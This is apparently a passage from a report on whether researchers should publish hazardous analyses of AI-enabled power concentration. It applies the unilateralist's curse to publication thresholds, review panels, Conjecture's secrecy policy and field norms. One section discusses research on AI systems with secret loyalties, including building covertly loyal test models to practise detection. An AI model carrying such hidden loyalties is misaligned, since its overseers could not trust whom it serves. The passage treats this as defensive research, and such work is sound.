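An author with a risky draft may not know who else has the same idea, and asking around could spread it. She can still reduce the chance that she wrongly releases it herself. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in a unilateralist situation become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. Two of the ways they suggest to follow it need no communication. The author can hold the analysis to a higher standard before releasing it, or imagine how the others would vote on its release.

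### Judging as if nobody else would publish

When a researcher thinks an analysis is worth publishing, her decision matters only if everyone else withholds the same material, since otherwise it will be released anyway. If everyone else does withhold it, her estimate of its value is probably the most favourable in the group. She should therefore ask what the analysis is worth on the assumption that all the others considered it and decided not to publish.

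Careful bidders reason the same way to avoid the winner's curse. They estimate what the item is worth on the assumption that they have won, and bid that lower amount, which is called bid shading. Richard Thaler told Michigan Public (2025) that bidders should ask, "if I win the auction, will I be happy?" An author could ask whether she would be glad to learn that the analysis came out only because she chose to publish it.

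A bidder with more rivals should be more cautious, but Thaler points out that she also has a reason to bid more, since she is otherwise unlikely to win. An author who cares only about the common good has no similar reason to be less cautious, because it makes no difference to her who publishes.

Auction theory also suggests, by analogy, that a newcomer to research on power concentration should be slower to publish a risky analysis than someone who knows the field well. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Robert Wilson showed that bidders bid further below their own estimates when the value is more uncertain, and that those who know less than their rivals bid even lower or stay out.

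### How high to set the threshold

The publication threshold, T, is how good an analysis must look to its author before she releases it. In the basic model T is zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best T for a group whose members all use the same one. They assumed that V follows a standard normal distribution, so harmful and useful analyses are equally common, and that errors are independent and also standard normal. The best threshold is then 0 for one researcher, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. Extending the calculation to twelve gives about 1.6.

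To see where these numbers come from, suppose there are two researchers. The author's estimate is +0.4, and her colleague, who uses the threshold of 0.54, has not published.

1. Judging alone, she should expect V to be +0.20. Estimates vary as much because of error as because of real differences between analyses, so she halves her figure.
2. Before she takes the colleague's silence into account, +0.20 is also her best guess of the colleague's estimate. There is a 61% chance that it lies below 0.54.
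3. Silence means that it does lie below 0.54. That lowers her best guess of the colleague's estimate to about −0.57.
4. Each unit by which this guess falls lowers the expected V by a third of a unit. The drop of 0.77 takes off 0.26, which leaves about −0.06.

An analysis that looked mildly useful now looks mildly harmful, so she should withhold it. The threshold is 0.54 because the two effects cancel at that estimate.

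| Researchers | Threshold (T) | Release at V = −1 if everyone uses 0 | Release at V = −1 if everyone uses T | Release at V = +1 if everyone uses T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 9% | 94% |
| 12 | 1.6 | 87% | 5% | 98% |

With four researchers, the higher threshold reduces the chance of releasing the harmful analysis from 50% to 9%. It also reduces the chance of releasing a useful analysis with V = +1 from almost certain to 94%. In expected value, the threshold saves 0.41 units on the harmful analysis and loses 0.06 on the useful one. Larger groups even do better than smaller ones, because only one person has to rate a useful analysis very highly for it to be released, while few people make an error large enough to put a harmful one over the higher threshold.

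The thresholds depend on the assumptions. If authors had reason to think that analyses in this field do good on average, with a mean V of +1, a lone author should publish at any estimate above −1, even if the evidence is somewhat unfavourable. For two authors the threshold would be about −0.1, so the curse would still be a reason for more caution than a lone author needs. If the two researchers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their threshold would fall from 0.54 to about 0.39, because the silence of a colleague who tends to make the same mistakes is weaker evidence.

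### When the number of researchers is wrong

An author needs some idea of N to choose a threshold, and N is very hard to estimate in this field. Suppose she believes that four people could publish a useful analysis, with V = +1, when only she could. With a threshold of 1, she releases it 50% of the time, compared with 84% with a threshold of 0. If she believed that twelve people could publish it, she would release it only 27% of the time. If she withholds it, the public misses the warning, because nobody else can publish it.

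The opposite mistake is about as bad. If four researchers each believe they are alone and use a threshold of 0, they release a harmful analysis (V = −1) 50% of the time instead of 9%. So erring toward caution is no safer in general than erring toward openness.

The rule also needs wide adoption. If three of the four researchers use a threshold of 1 and the fourth uses 0, the chance of releasing the harmful analysis rises from 9% to 21%. The other three can do little about this, because raising their own thresholds doesn't stop the fourth from publishing.

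However, nobody who wants to benefit everyone has a reason to be that fourth person. Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that if identical, well-meaning people who cannot communicate all follow the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone. An author who thinks her colleagues are careless should be more cautious herself. In the two-person case, if her colleague publishes at any estimate above 0, her best threshold is about 0.84, because that colleague stays silent only if the analysis looks harmful to him.

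### Whether people can reason this way

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could apply the method as stated, because humans only approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real initiative can seldom be expressed as a single number.

Experiments support the doubt. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports a voting experiment in which subjects did best if they asked what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. Between 50% and 80% failed to act on this, depending on the feedback they received, and neither hints nor experience solved the problem. Subjects learned much more easily from events that had actually happened.

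Later work found the same pattern in experiments on auctions, committee votes, asset trading and contributions to a public good, which Ellis and Spiegler (2026) review in *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking*. In all four, people came closer to the rational choice when they could see what others had done than when they had to imagine it. This weakens the case for a remedy that asks an author to imagine her colleagues' silence and learn from it.

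Practice helps, but only within narrow limits. In *Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin report that bidders who had learned not to overpay in auctions with four bidders overpaid again when there were seven. Similarly, restraint learned in a field of a dozen people could be too weak once the field has grown.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers some evidence on the other side. It cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues in which firms behaved "impressively" rationally in US federal auctions. But those firms got feedback on their decisions that authors in this field mostly lack.

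Authors can also reduce their own errors, which doesn't require guessing about anyone else. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post on campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, recommends searching one's own reasoning for flaws and imagining in advance how the initiative could fail. In its example, ten organizations each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful initiative, which leaves a 35% chance that none of them goes ahead. If checks within each organization cut the error rate to 7%, as the post supposes, that chance rises to 48%, though a harmful initiative would still go ahead more often than not.

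### Imagining a vote

The other rule from Bostrom and colleagues that researchers can apply alone is to publish only if they think a majority of those able to publish would vote in favour. They can apply it without calculating a threshold. If everyone predicted the vote correctly, the group would follow the majority's opinion without anyone having to consult the others.

The rule's weak point is that an author has to predict how her colleagues would vote. Suppose she knows nothing about them except that they judge about as well as she does. Her own estimate is then her only evidence of what they think, so if the analysis looks good to her, she should expect it to look good to most of them, and the imagined vote will match her own opinion. With four such authors, a harmful analysis at V = −1 would still be published 50% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues accept that authors often overestimate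 how far others agree with them, but still expect the rule to help somewhat, provided that the most optimistic authors realize they are optimistic.

An author therefore needs some independent evidence of her colleagues' views. In a small field she may have it. For example, the caution in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups suggests that its three authors would vote against releasing a far more operational draft.

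She also has to decide who gets a vote. Limiting the vote to people able to publish can bias the result, since some researchers may lack a draft because they thought the idea too dangerous to develop. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could instead include everyone competent to judge, or everyone the decision affects. They also see a case for leaving out anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

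Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, shows how much the result of an imagined vote can depend on who is included. Most people with clearance to read the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have gone against it, but a vote that included the public might have favored it. An employee who worked out how the leaders of her own AI company could entrench themselves would face the same difficulty, since the others able to publish the analysis might be those leaders and people loyal to them.

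### Where restraint matters most

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong accepted the argument for the principle of conformity but questioned how often anyone needs it. Institutions have adapted to past problems, and many work well even though individuals misjudge things. In one example, a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch such dangers. Similarly, a market benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

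Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for small risks of extreme harm, for areas with weak regulation and for new technologies. Future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, fell into all three categories. There is little data on extreme risks, so people have to rely on models, and they reach widely different conclusions.

As with the malaria molecule, some protections remain after a power-concentration analysis is published. Company safeguards, courts and reluctant colleagues may stop an attempt to seize power that the analysis inspired. But none of them checks the text before it appears or can withdraw it afterwards, and researchers in this field consider them too weak against advanced AI. Armstrong's reasons for worrying less about the curse therefore apply only partly here, while the reasons for caution apply in full.

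### What to infer when nobody else has published

An author who finds that nobody has published her idea might conclude that others considered it and decided against it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines how far this reasoning can go. In its model, an analysis is equally likely to be good or bad, and each author has an impression that is right with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 75% and there are twelve authors. If the other eleven would each have published on a favourable impression, their silence means that all eleven had unfavourable ones. The twelfth author should then put the chance that the analysis is good at about 1 in 59,000, even if her own impression is favourable.

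But if everyone reasons like this, they all keep quiet whatever their impressions, and nobody can learn anything from the others' silence. Each author then has only her own judgment to go on and should publish if she likes the analysis, which starts the argument again. One stable solution is for each author with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, at random. By the post's calculation, that should be about 15% of the time when there are 15 authors.

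On those figures, a bad analysis is published 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their impression, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. The average error rate is 30%, slightly worse than the 25% of a single author deciding alone. A majority vote among the same 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Thresholds work much better in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, where estimates come in degrees, so an author can hold back a weakly favourable one and release a strongly favourable one. Randomizing is also fragile. Armstrong showed that when the best strategy involves chance, one person can change the odds without affecting the expected outcome. An author who always published would therefore do no expected harm as long as the others kept to 15%, but if they all did the same, the curse would return in full.

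Both models assume that every colleague had the analysis and decided whether to publish it. But a colleague may never have had the idea, or may have lacked the time to write it up. Only a deliberate decision to withhold is evidence that the analysis is harmful. In the earlier two-person example, the author with an estimate of +0.4 should hold back only if there is at least an 85% chance that her colleague considered the same analysis.

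The table covers the case of eleven silent colleagues. It again assumes that impressions are right 75% of the time and that colleagues publish if their impression is favourable. The author's impression is favourable, so before she considers anyone else she is 75% confident that the analysis is good.

| Chance that each colleague had the analysis and decided on it | Author's confidence that it is good |
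|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | under 0.01% |

Her confidence falls below one half once the chance that each colleague has considered the idea exceeds about 18%. In a large enough group, even a modest chance can justify holding back.

However, the table is calculated as if each colleague had or missed the idea independently, which is rarely how ideas spread. Depending on how obvious it is, an idea may occur to nearly everyone or to almost nobody. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all eleven considered the analysis and a 50% chance that none did. If all of them had, at least one would very probably have published it, even if it was harmful. Their silence therefore suggests that none of them had the idea, so the author's confidence falls only from 75% to 74%. If her colleagues are known to be cautious, their silence is less surprising and it is harder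 to rule out that they had the idea, but each silence is also weaker evidence about V.

People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the common good. Madsen and Yousefi, who model when missing evidence should count as evidence, suggest that a source's silence often reflects a conflict between motives. A researcher on power concentration might withhold a sound analysis to avoid offending an employer, a funder or an AI company whose cooperation she needs. Another author who read her silence as a judgment about V would be deferring to her worries about her career.

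*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests asking how likely it is that others have already had the idea and, if so, why nobody has acted on it. An idea that follows in one step from well-known papers has probably occurred to others, but one that depends on an unusual combination of expertise may be new. If several authors discuss a topic and all stop just short of the same point, they may have left it out on purpose.

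The time since an idea became possible can also help explain why no one else has published it. A month after the publication that made it possible, colleagues may not have finished writing, but after two years that explanation is much weaker. The blog post adds that the earlier someone acts alone, the more likely it is that she has acted too early. Waiting would therefore give an author better evidence about what her colleagues think, though her warning might come too late.

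## Consultation and shared review before publication

An author can ask her colleagues what they think instead of guessing. In consultation, she asks others whether to publish but makes the decision herself. In shared review, she hands all or part of the decision to a group that follows an agreed rule.

### Advice and binding decisions

Sometimes a conversation is enough to settle a disagreement about whether to publish. Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning "a first line of defense", since people who disagree about an initiative may simply know different things about it. But talking takes time, people who have the same idea may be unable to find one another, and some will still disagree after a thorough briefing. When the material is hazardous, people may also disagree about whether to tell even a colleague.

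Advice also helps only as far as the author follows it. Suppose an analysis is moderately harmful (V = −1) and five colleagues each give the author an independent estimate of its value, as accurate as her own. If she ignores them, she wrongly publishes 16% of the time. The rate falls to 3% if she gives their average the same weight as her own estimate, and to less than 1% if she weights all six estimates equally.

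That is a large gain for one author, but it shrinks when many people have the same analysis. If twelve authors each consult five colleagues of their own and give the colleagues' average half the weight, the chance that somebody publishes is still 34%. Consultation makes each author less likely to make a mistake, but the most optimistic of the twelve still determines whether the analysis is published.

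A binding rule takes the decision away from the most optimistic researcher. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately arbitrary example, in which only the tallest person able to undertake an initiative may decide on it. Among twelve researchers, this rule would cut the chance of releasing the harmful analysis from 87% to 16%, even though the tallest knows no more than the others, because height is unrelated to optimism. A vote works better still because it also corrects some of the mistakes one person would make. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", means that people who disagree with the decision must go along with it but need not change their minds.

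### Taking a draft through review

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, worked out a review procedure in some detail. It concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, but much of it would carry over. The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. They complete and sign a form that covers five points:

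- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction or limited access would reduce the danger
- how much to release
- when, or under what condition, to reconsider the decision

None of these points concerns the benefits of publication. V is a net effect, so reviewers who consider only harm will tend to underrate a draft. To judge the benefits of a power-concentration analysis, they would have to consider who could act on its warning and whether those people would learn of the danger some other way.

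Navaie's committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, and it can refuse the restriction if the form is incomplete. This guards against researchers who use danger as an excuse for selective secrecy. It does little about the unilateralist's curse, because an author who misses a hazard in her draft will publish it without calling a committee. Catching her mistake would require automatic review of certain kinds of draft, such as any that describes concrete steps for gaining power.

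Reviewers also need more options than approving or rejecting publication. Navaie's procedure has four levels of disclosure. The right-hand column below shows one way to adapt them to power-concentration research.

| Level | What Navaie would release | Possible equivalent for a power-concentration analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data and results | The full text |
| Public with redactions | The same, without the parts that would help an attacker | The general argument and the safeguards, without worked examples |
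| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders on agreed terms | The full text, to people who can fix the weakness |
| Delayed release | A notice now and the material later | The full text, once a safeguard is in place |

Navaie had code, model weights and test prompts in mind, which are easier to cut from a publication than an idea that runs through the whole argument. Controlled access and delay may therefore suit analyses of AI-enabled power concentration better than redaction.

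A group can choose among several versions by vote. Each reviewer names the most open version she could accept, and the group adopts the middle answer. Suppose one of five reviewers names full publication, two name a redacted text, one names controlled access and one names no release. The middle answer is the redacted text, which three of the five can accept.

Review can also begin before a draft exists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers register their plans with verification authorities, mainly to stop people from doing restricted research by accident. A plan reveals less than a finished analysis, which leaves reviewers less to judge. The paper concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. It also notes that existing American bodies that review medical research in advance are slow, though it expects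 automation to speed up such checks.

### Choosing a decision rule

The rule for combining the reviewers' opinions matters a great deal. The table assumes five reviewers who judge independently and have the same typical error as the researchers in the basic model.

| Rule | Harmful analysis released (V = −1) | Useful analysis released (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer may release | 58% | over 99.9% |
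| Three of five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |
| The average estimate must be above zero | 1% | 99% |

If publication requires unanimous agreement, a useful analysis is more likely to stay unpublished than to come out. This is the spoiler case, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one person can block a good initiative, so the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

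Requiring four of five votes is better than requiring a simple majority only if harmful drafts are much more common than useful ones. The two rules give different results only when exactly three reviewers are in favour. This happens with 15% of useful analyses and about 3% of harmful ones, so a three-to-two vote is 5.3 times as likely for a useful analysis as for a harmful one. A fourth vote is therefore worth requiring only if the group sees more than 5.3 harmful drafts for every useful one, or gives harm that much more weight. By the same reasoning, a fifth vote is worth requiring only if the ratio is above about 149.

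In the table, averaging the estimates does slightly better than a majority vote because it takes account of how strongly each reviewer feels. But it is easier to manipulate. If four reviewers rate a draft at +1 and the fifth rates it at −5, the average is −0.2 and the draft fails. A majority vote would pass the same draft, because it counts an extreme opinion no more than a mild one.

Absent reviewers can unintentionally change the approval rule. If one of the five never replies and the author still needs three votes, the chance of approving a useful analysis falls from 97% to 88%. A deadline helps if the group has agreed in advance how many votes are enough when someone misses it.

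The author also keeps a veto, since nobody can make her submit a draft. If she is the only person with the analysis and submits it only when she favours release, a majority panel publishes the useful analysis 82% of the time and the harmful one 0.5% of the time. The panel can correct her when she is too optimistic about release, but not when she is too pessimistic, because it never sees the drafts she withholds.

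### Conjecture's experiment

At least one AI safety company, Conjecture, put shared review into practice. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) applied to employees, interns and collaborators. It covered discoveries that could speed up AGI development but did not address the concentration of power.

Conjecture classed each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. A private project was open to particular groups, such as the whole company, and anyone could know about a public one. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, served as coordinator and had access to everything. At the start of a project, he and the project's leader discussed what information it would cover, where that information already existed, and who needed to know it. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse.

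Making a private project public was much harder, because every member and a "strong majority" of trusted outsiders had to agree. When Conjecture posted the policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, it listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two other alignment researchers as possible trusted outsiders, but none had confirmed yet.

This combination of rules would suppress most useful work. Suppose a project has five members, a strong majority means four of five outsiders, and all ten people judge independently. A useful analysis with V = +1 would be published 35% of the time, and a harmful one with V = −1 less than once in three million cases. With ten project members, the useful analysis would be published only 15% of the time, because each additional member has a veto. Conjecture deliberately leaned towards secrecy because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. The same rules would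 be a poor fit for research partly meant to warn the public.

Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022) reported that the policy was binding on all employees. Many people and organisations had praised it, but none had publicly committed to a similar one, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. The retrospective gives no count of the projects that members or outsiders had refused to release. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* notes that some of Conjecture's research may have stayed unpublished because of the policy. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and there is little public evidence of how well its rules worked.

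### Five peers from different organisations

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a much lighter peer review for information hazards. On certain agreed topics, an author would ask at least five peers from different organisations whether to publish. The commenter worried about too much caution, because people who are unsure how to handle a hazard seem to err on the side of not publishing. The suggestion does not specify whether the author must follow the peers' advice or what happens if the peers disagree.

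For power-concentration research, the main advantage of consulting peers is that it needs no new institution. But the field is so small that five peers from five organisations would make up much of it, and some of them might be working on the same idea.

As of early December 2026, no group that studies AI-enabled power concentration appears to have published a procedure of this kind. Some may follow private rules, and authors circulate drafts for comment, as Forethought did. But outsiders cannot tell who decides whether to publish, what rule they follow, or whether anyone has ever refused.

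### Paying researchers to stay silent

Effective Altruism Forum writer niplav and a co-author designed a scheme called Bad IDEA ("Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists"). It tries to reward people for keeping hazardous information private, without asking anyone to read the material first. The scheme uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Anyone with the text can recompute the code, but nobody can recover the text from the code.

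1. A researcher who discovers a hazardous idea writes a description of it, computes the hash and sends only the hash to the organisation that runs the scheme.
2. If someone else later publishes the idea, the researcher sends in the description. The organisation recomputes the hash, which proves that she had the idea earlier and had not altered the description.
3. The organisation estimates how dangerous the idea is and pays her. The payment rises with the danger and with the time she kept quiet, and it falls if many people had found the same idea.

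She can also ask for part of the money before anyone publishes, but then she has to reveal the description sooner. The description should be long, since an outsider could guess a short one and check the guess against the hash.

The two authors, who had spent about six hours on the scheme, expected people to game the payments and worried that it would encourage researchers to look for hazards or create them. To offset this, one version of the formula pays less for ideas that nobody else was likely to find. Even so, they thought the scheme would probably do more harm than good in biosecurity, though they expected a net benefit for research that makes AI more capable.

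A register of hashes would help power-concentration research by giving a rough count of the ideas that researchers had deliberately withheld, which nobody can observe at present. But nobody could tell from it that two researchers had the same idea, because different wording produces a different hash. Payment would reward silence about useful warnings as well as harmful ones if the organisation judged only the danger. Over time, the organisation's staff would also read descriptions of many dangerous ideas, which would make them a risk themselves.

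### Consultation can spread the material

Each reviewer is another person who could leak the draft. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all of them do. If each has a 99% chance, that rises to 74%. For a panel of five reviewers, the chances are 77% and 95%.

Whether to take that risk depends on what the author would do without consulting. Suppose her analysis has V = −1 and she is about to publish it. If she first submits it to a majority vote of five reviewers, each 95% likely to keep it confidential, and any leak makes the material public, it comes out only 25% of the time, mostly through leaks. But if she was going to withhold it, consulting the same five raises the chance of release from zero to 25%. Consultation is therefore safest for an author who leans towards publishing. An author who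 leans towards withholding might still consult, since her analysis may contain a useful warning, but she could begin by describing the topic in general terms to one or two people.

Reviewers should also agree to accept the result of the review before they see the draft. Otherwise, consulting them can create a unilateralist situation where there was none, because each of them could publish the analysis alone. Suppose an author is the only person with a harmful analysis (V = −1), and the chance that she releases it is 16%. If she shows it to five people and all six act on their own judgment, the chance of release rises to 65%.

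A five-member panel can limit how far the material spreads by reading it one member at a time and stopping once three agree. The result is always the same as if all five had voted. At V = −1 or V = +1, three readers are enough 60% of the time, and the average number needed is 3.5. If each reader has a 95% chance of keeping the material confidential, this lowers the chance of a leak from 23% to 16%.

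Conjecture advised its staff to keep a list of everyone who knew a secret, to prefer discussing it aloud, and to share documents in a form that hid the editing history, which can preserve deleted passages. It recognised that secrecy is stressful and that lonely or anxious people are more likely to reveal secrets. It considered giving people on secret projects some open work, and letting a confidant know about a project in outline.

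Navaie wants a public log of every restriction, listing the kind of material withheld, the reviewers' names and the date for reconsidering the decision, so that others can challenge it. Conjecture, by contrast, told its staff to avoid implying that hazards existed, though they had to be honest about the policy if asked directly. A public log makes reviewers accountable, but it may also point a power-seeker towards people who know something useful. Using broad categories or delaying the publication of each entry would reduce that risk.

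### Who picks the reviewers

Authors often ask friends to review their work, and friends tend to judge a text more kindly than strangers do. If each of five reviewers overrates a harmful analysis (V = −1) by half a standard deviation, a majority approves it 17% of the time, compared with 3% if the reviewers are unbiased. If each overrates it by a full standard deviation, a majority approves it half the time.

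Giving the author a vote makes approval more likely. On a three-person panel like Navaie's, an author who favours release would need just one more vote if the majority decided. At V = −1, she would get it 29% of the time, while three outsiders would approve the same draft only 7% of the time. The author should explain her reasoning to the panel, but the case for giving her a vote is weak. It would also help if someone else drew the reviewers at random from a standing list. Navaie requires committee members to sign their decisions, which gives them a further reason to be careful, since a bad decision could damage their reputations.

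Random selection doesn't help if everyone on the list has the same funders and assumptions. If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, a majority of five approves the harmful analysis about 11% of the time. People from other backgrounds, such as scholars of coups or former officials, would make different mistakes. But they might also know less about AI and have less practice at keeping this kind of secret, and recruiting them spreads the material beyond the usual circle of reviewers.

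Power-concentration research has an additional problem, because some of its best-informed reviewers work for the institutions it studies. An employee of an AI company may know better than anyone whether a safeguard would hold, but should not help decide whether the public learns how that company's leaders could entrench themselves. Navaie's procedure would let a company's internal safety team replace the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but would still require an outsider to help review the more serious claims. For this subject, it would be safer to ask employees for facts and leave the vote on publication to others.

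### Trying another panel

A panel's refusal gives little protection if the author can ask another panel. If she can try up to ten independent panels of five, each deciding by majority, and stops at the first approval, a harmful analysis (V = −1) is approved 27% of the time. She may be acting in good faith, because she may sincerely think the first panel misunderstood her, and panels do sometimes reject useful analyses.

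Some form of appeal is therefore worth keeping, but it should take the earlier result into account. One appeal to a fresh panel of five roughly doubles the chance of approving the harmful analysis, to 6%. If both panels' votes are counted together and the author needs six of the ten, the appeal raises the original chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Under Navaie's procedure, anyone who contests a restriction gets a second review, and at least half of the new committee must have had no part in the first decision. But Navaie does not require the new committee to give the first decision any weight.

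The same thing can happen even if no author asks twice. If ten authors have the same harmful analysis and each takes it to a separate panel, the chance that at least one panel approves it is again 27%. This is the unilateralist's curse with panels in place of individual researchers. To prevent it, the panels would have to recognise that they were reviewing the same idea and make one decision together. They could compare brief, general descriptions through a coordinator, who would then know more about the field's unpublished hazards than anyone else.

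## Field norms and gatekeepers, and where they stop working

A panel can only review the drafts that authors bring to it. A norm, meaning a rule that people in a field expect one another to follow, can also influence an author who consults nobody. Gatekeepers such as journals, funders and employers can enforce a norm by refusing work that breaks it.

### Obeying a rule without agreeing with it

Suppose an arbitrary rule lets only the tallest person able to publish decide whether to do so. Twelve researchers have the same moderately harmful analysis (V = −1), and the most optimistic of them, who is not the tallest, rates it at +0.6. The rule gives her no new evidence and no reason to revise her estimate. She can still believe her colleagues are wrong and tell them so, but she must not publish.

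Letting the tallest researcher decide whether to publish is enough to lift the curse, because the most optimistic researcher's optimism does no damage unless she acts on it, and the tallest researcher is no more likely to be optimistic than anyone else. Researchers don't have to work out what a colleague's silence means, which most people do badly, but each must know who else has the analysis.

Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend letting the tallest person decide. That rule offers no protection if the tallest person is biased, and they think people would be very unlikely to accept it. A more realistic norm is to defer to existing laws and customs wherever the curse would disappear if everyone did so. But laws are mostly national, so the country with the most favorable view of an initiative would permit it, and the curse would return among countries. The existing authority may also be biased.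 That is a serious problem for research on AI-enabled power concentration, because the obvious authorities are governments and AI companies, whose leaders might entrench themselves.

An author who is confident that her draft would do good may wonder why she should obey a norm against publishing it. One answer is rule consequentialism, the view that right actions are those that follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. On this view, she can think the norm is wrong in this case and still consider herself bound by it. Bostrom and colleagues add that people with other moral views can treat such norms as practical guidance for serving the common good. A norm against publishing changes the outcome only if someone who disagrees with it complies, because an author who already thinks her draft is harmful would withhold it anyway.

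### Norms about what to write

The norms proposed for this field mostly concern what an analysis contains. 80,000 Hours recommends work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, and considers transparency measures and audits of AI systems safer in this respect than detailed threat modelling. It also suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" in place of "power grabs". People who lack good judgement about how such work could backfire, and have nobody with good judgement to advise them, should probably work on something else.

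An author can follow this advice without estimating how many others could publish the same material, but each part of the advice has a weakness.

A preference for mitigations limits what both would-be usurpers and defenders can learn. A paper that recommends an audit has to explain what the auditors should look for. Davidson and Longview have both asked for threat modelling, so an author who avoids it may be turning down a funder's request.

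Milder language mainly reduces the danger of provoking opposition or a scramble for power. It doesn't reduce the danger of teaching someone how to seize power, since a plan in neutral terms is as easy to copy as one in alarming terms. It may also make a warning easier to ignore. And it's hard to use consistently, since even the 80,000 Hours overview that recommends it has a section headed "AI-enabled power grabs".

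The advice about judgement reduces the number of potential publishers, N, but the effect depends on who leaves. Suppose six of twelve researchers tend to overrate drafts by half a standard deviation and the other six tend to underrate them by as much. Together they release an analysis with V = −1 in 93% of cases. That drops to 34% if the six optimists leave the field, but only to 89% if the six cautious researchers leave. People who doubt their own judgement seem more likely to be cautious, so advice that relies on self-assessment could remove mostly cautious researchers and do little to prevent release.

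Advice to avoid "detailed" threat modelling has a more general problem, which is that each author decides what counts as detailed. The most optimistic author then sets the level of detail, as she would without a norm. To replace private judgement, a norm has to be specific enough for other people to see whether an author has followed it.

An exchange in 2026 produced a more specific rule. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, proposed a research programme on AI systems with hidden loyalties, which includes building test models with such loyalties so that researchers can practise detecting them. A reader commented under *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a forum post that summarises the paper, that this seemed "very dual use", meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders.

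One of the authors, speaking personally, agreed, replying that researchers need good prototypes to study but that it would be bad to explain how to make a secretly loyal model. One option is to build the test models and publish the findings, but not how to make them. The author wanted defences to be mature before such attacks occur in the real world and knew of no better way to get there than artificial stress tests, an answer the reader accepted.

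This rule is easier to check than general advice about detail, because anyone can see whether a paper contains a recipe. But it fits awkwardly with the research agenda, which calls for test models that others can reproduce. The agenda also proposes finding out which ways of installing a secret loyalty are practical, and the results would be hard to report without describing the methods. The post asks for "responsible disclosure standards" when researchers share test models, but doesn't set any out. One solution would be to give the method only to vetted laboratories.

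The rule is also less useful outside experimental work. In an argument about how a leader could do without human subordinates, the method and the finding may be the same few sentences.

### What biology's gatekeepers caught

Biologists have much more experience with such norms. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. A microbiologist could follow this agreement even while thinking the experiments were safe. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

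The moratorium had some advantages that a norm on power-concentration analyses would lack. It covered experiments, which require a laboratory, materials and usually colleagues who would notice a violation, whereas an analyst needs only a computer. It also lasted less than a year, while a norm against publishing certain ideas might have to last until safeguards exist, which could take many years.

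The next attempt concerned publication itself. In early 2003, an informal group of 32 mostly American journal editors agreed to voluntary guidelines (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). They would review, modify and if necessary reject papers where "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". According to *Dual dual-use research of concern*, the editors' only safeguard for other channels, including seminars and web postings, was that scientists should be careful.

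Journals then found few manuscripts that raised security concerns. Of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the journals of the American Society for Microbiology, only three (about one in 5,300) went through additional security review. The Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, identified 28 (about one in 2,600) with potential for misuse, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged only two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014, and rejected both for lack of scientific merit.

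Rappert gives reasons to suspect that the screening missed some dangerous papers, although such papers may also be rare, or scientists may withhold them before any editor sees them. The new procedures required reviewers to weigh benefits against harms without specifying how, and several scientific bodies thought that researchers were largely unaware of how others could misuse their work. American spending on biodefence research had also grown by billions of dollars, which should have produced more worrying papers. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* notes that even when editors recognised a hazard, they almost always published the work in full. They usually asked the authors for more details on safety and security methods, and often added an editorial about the work's scientific value.

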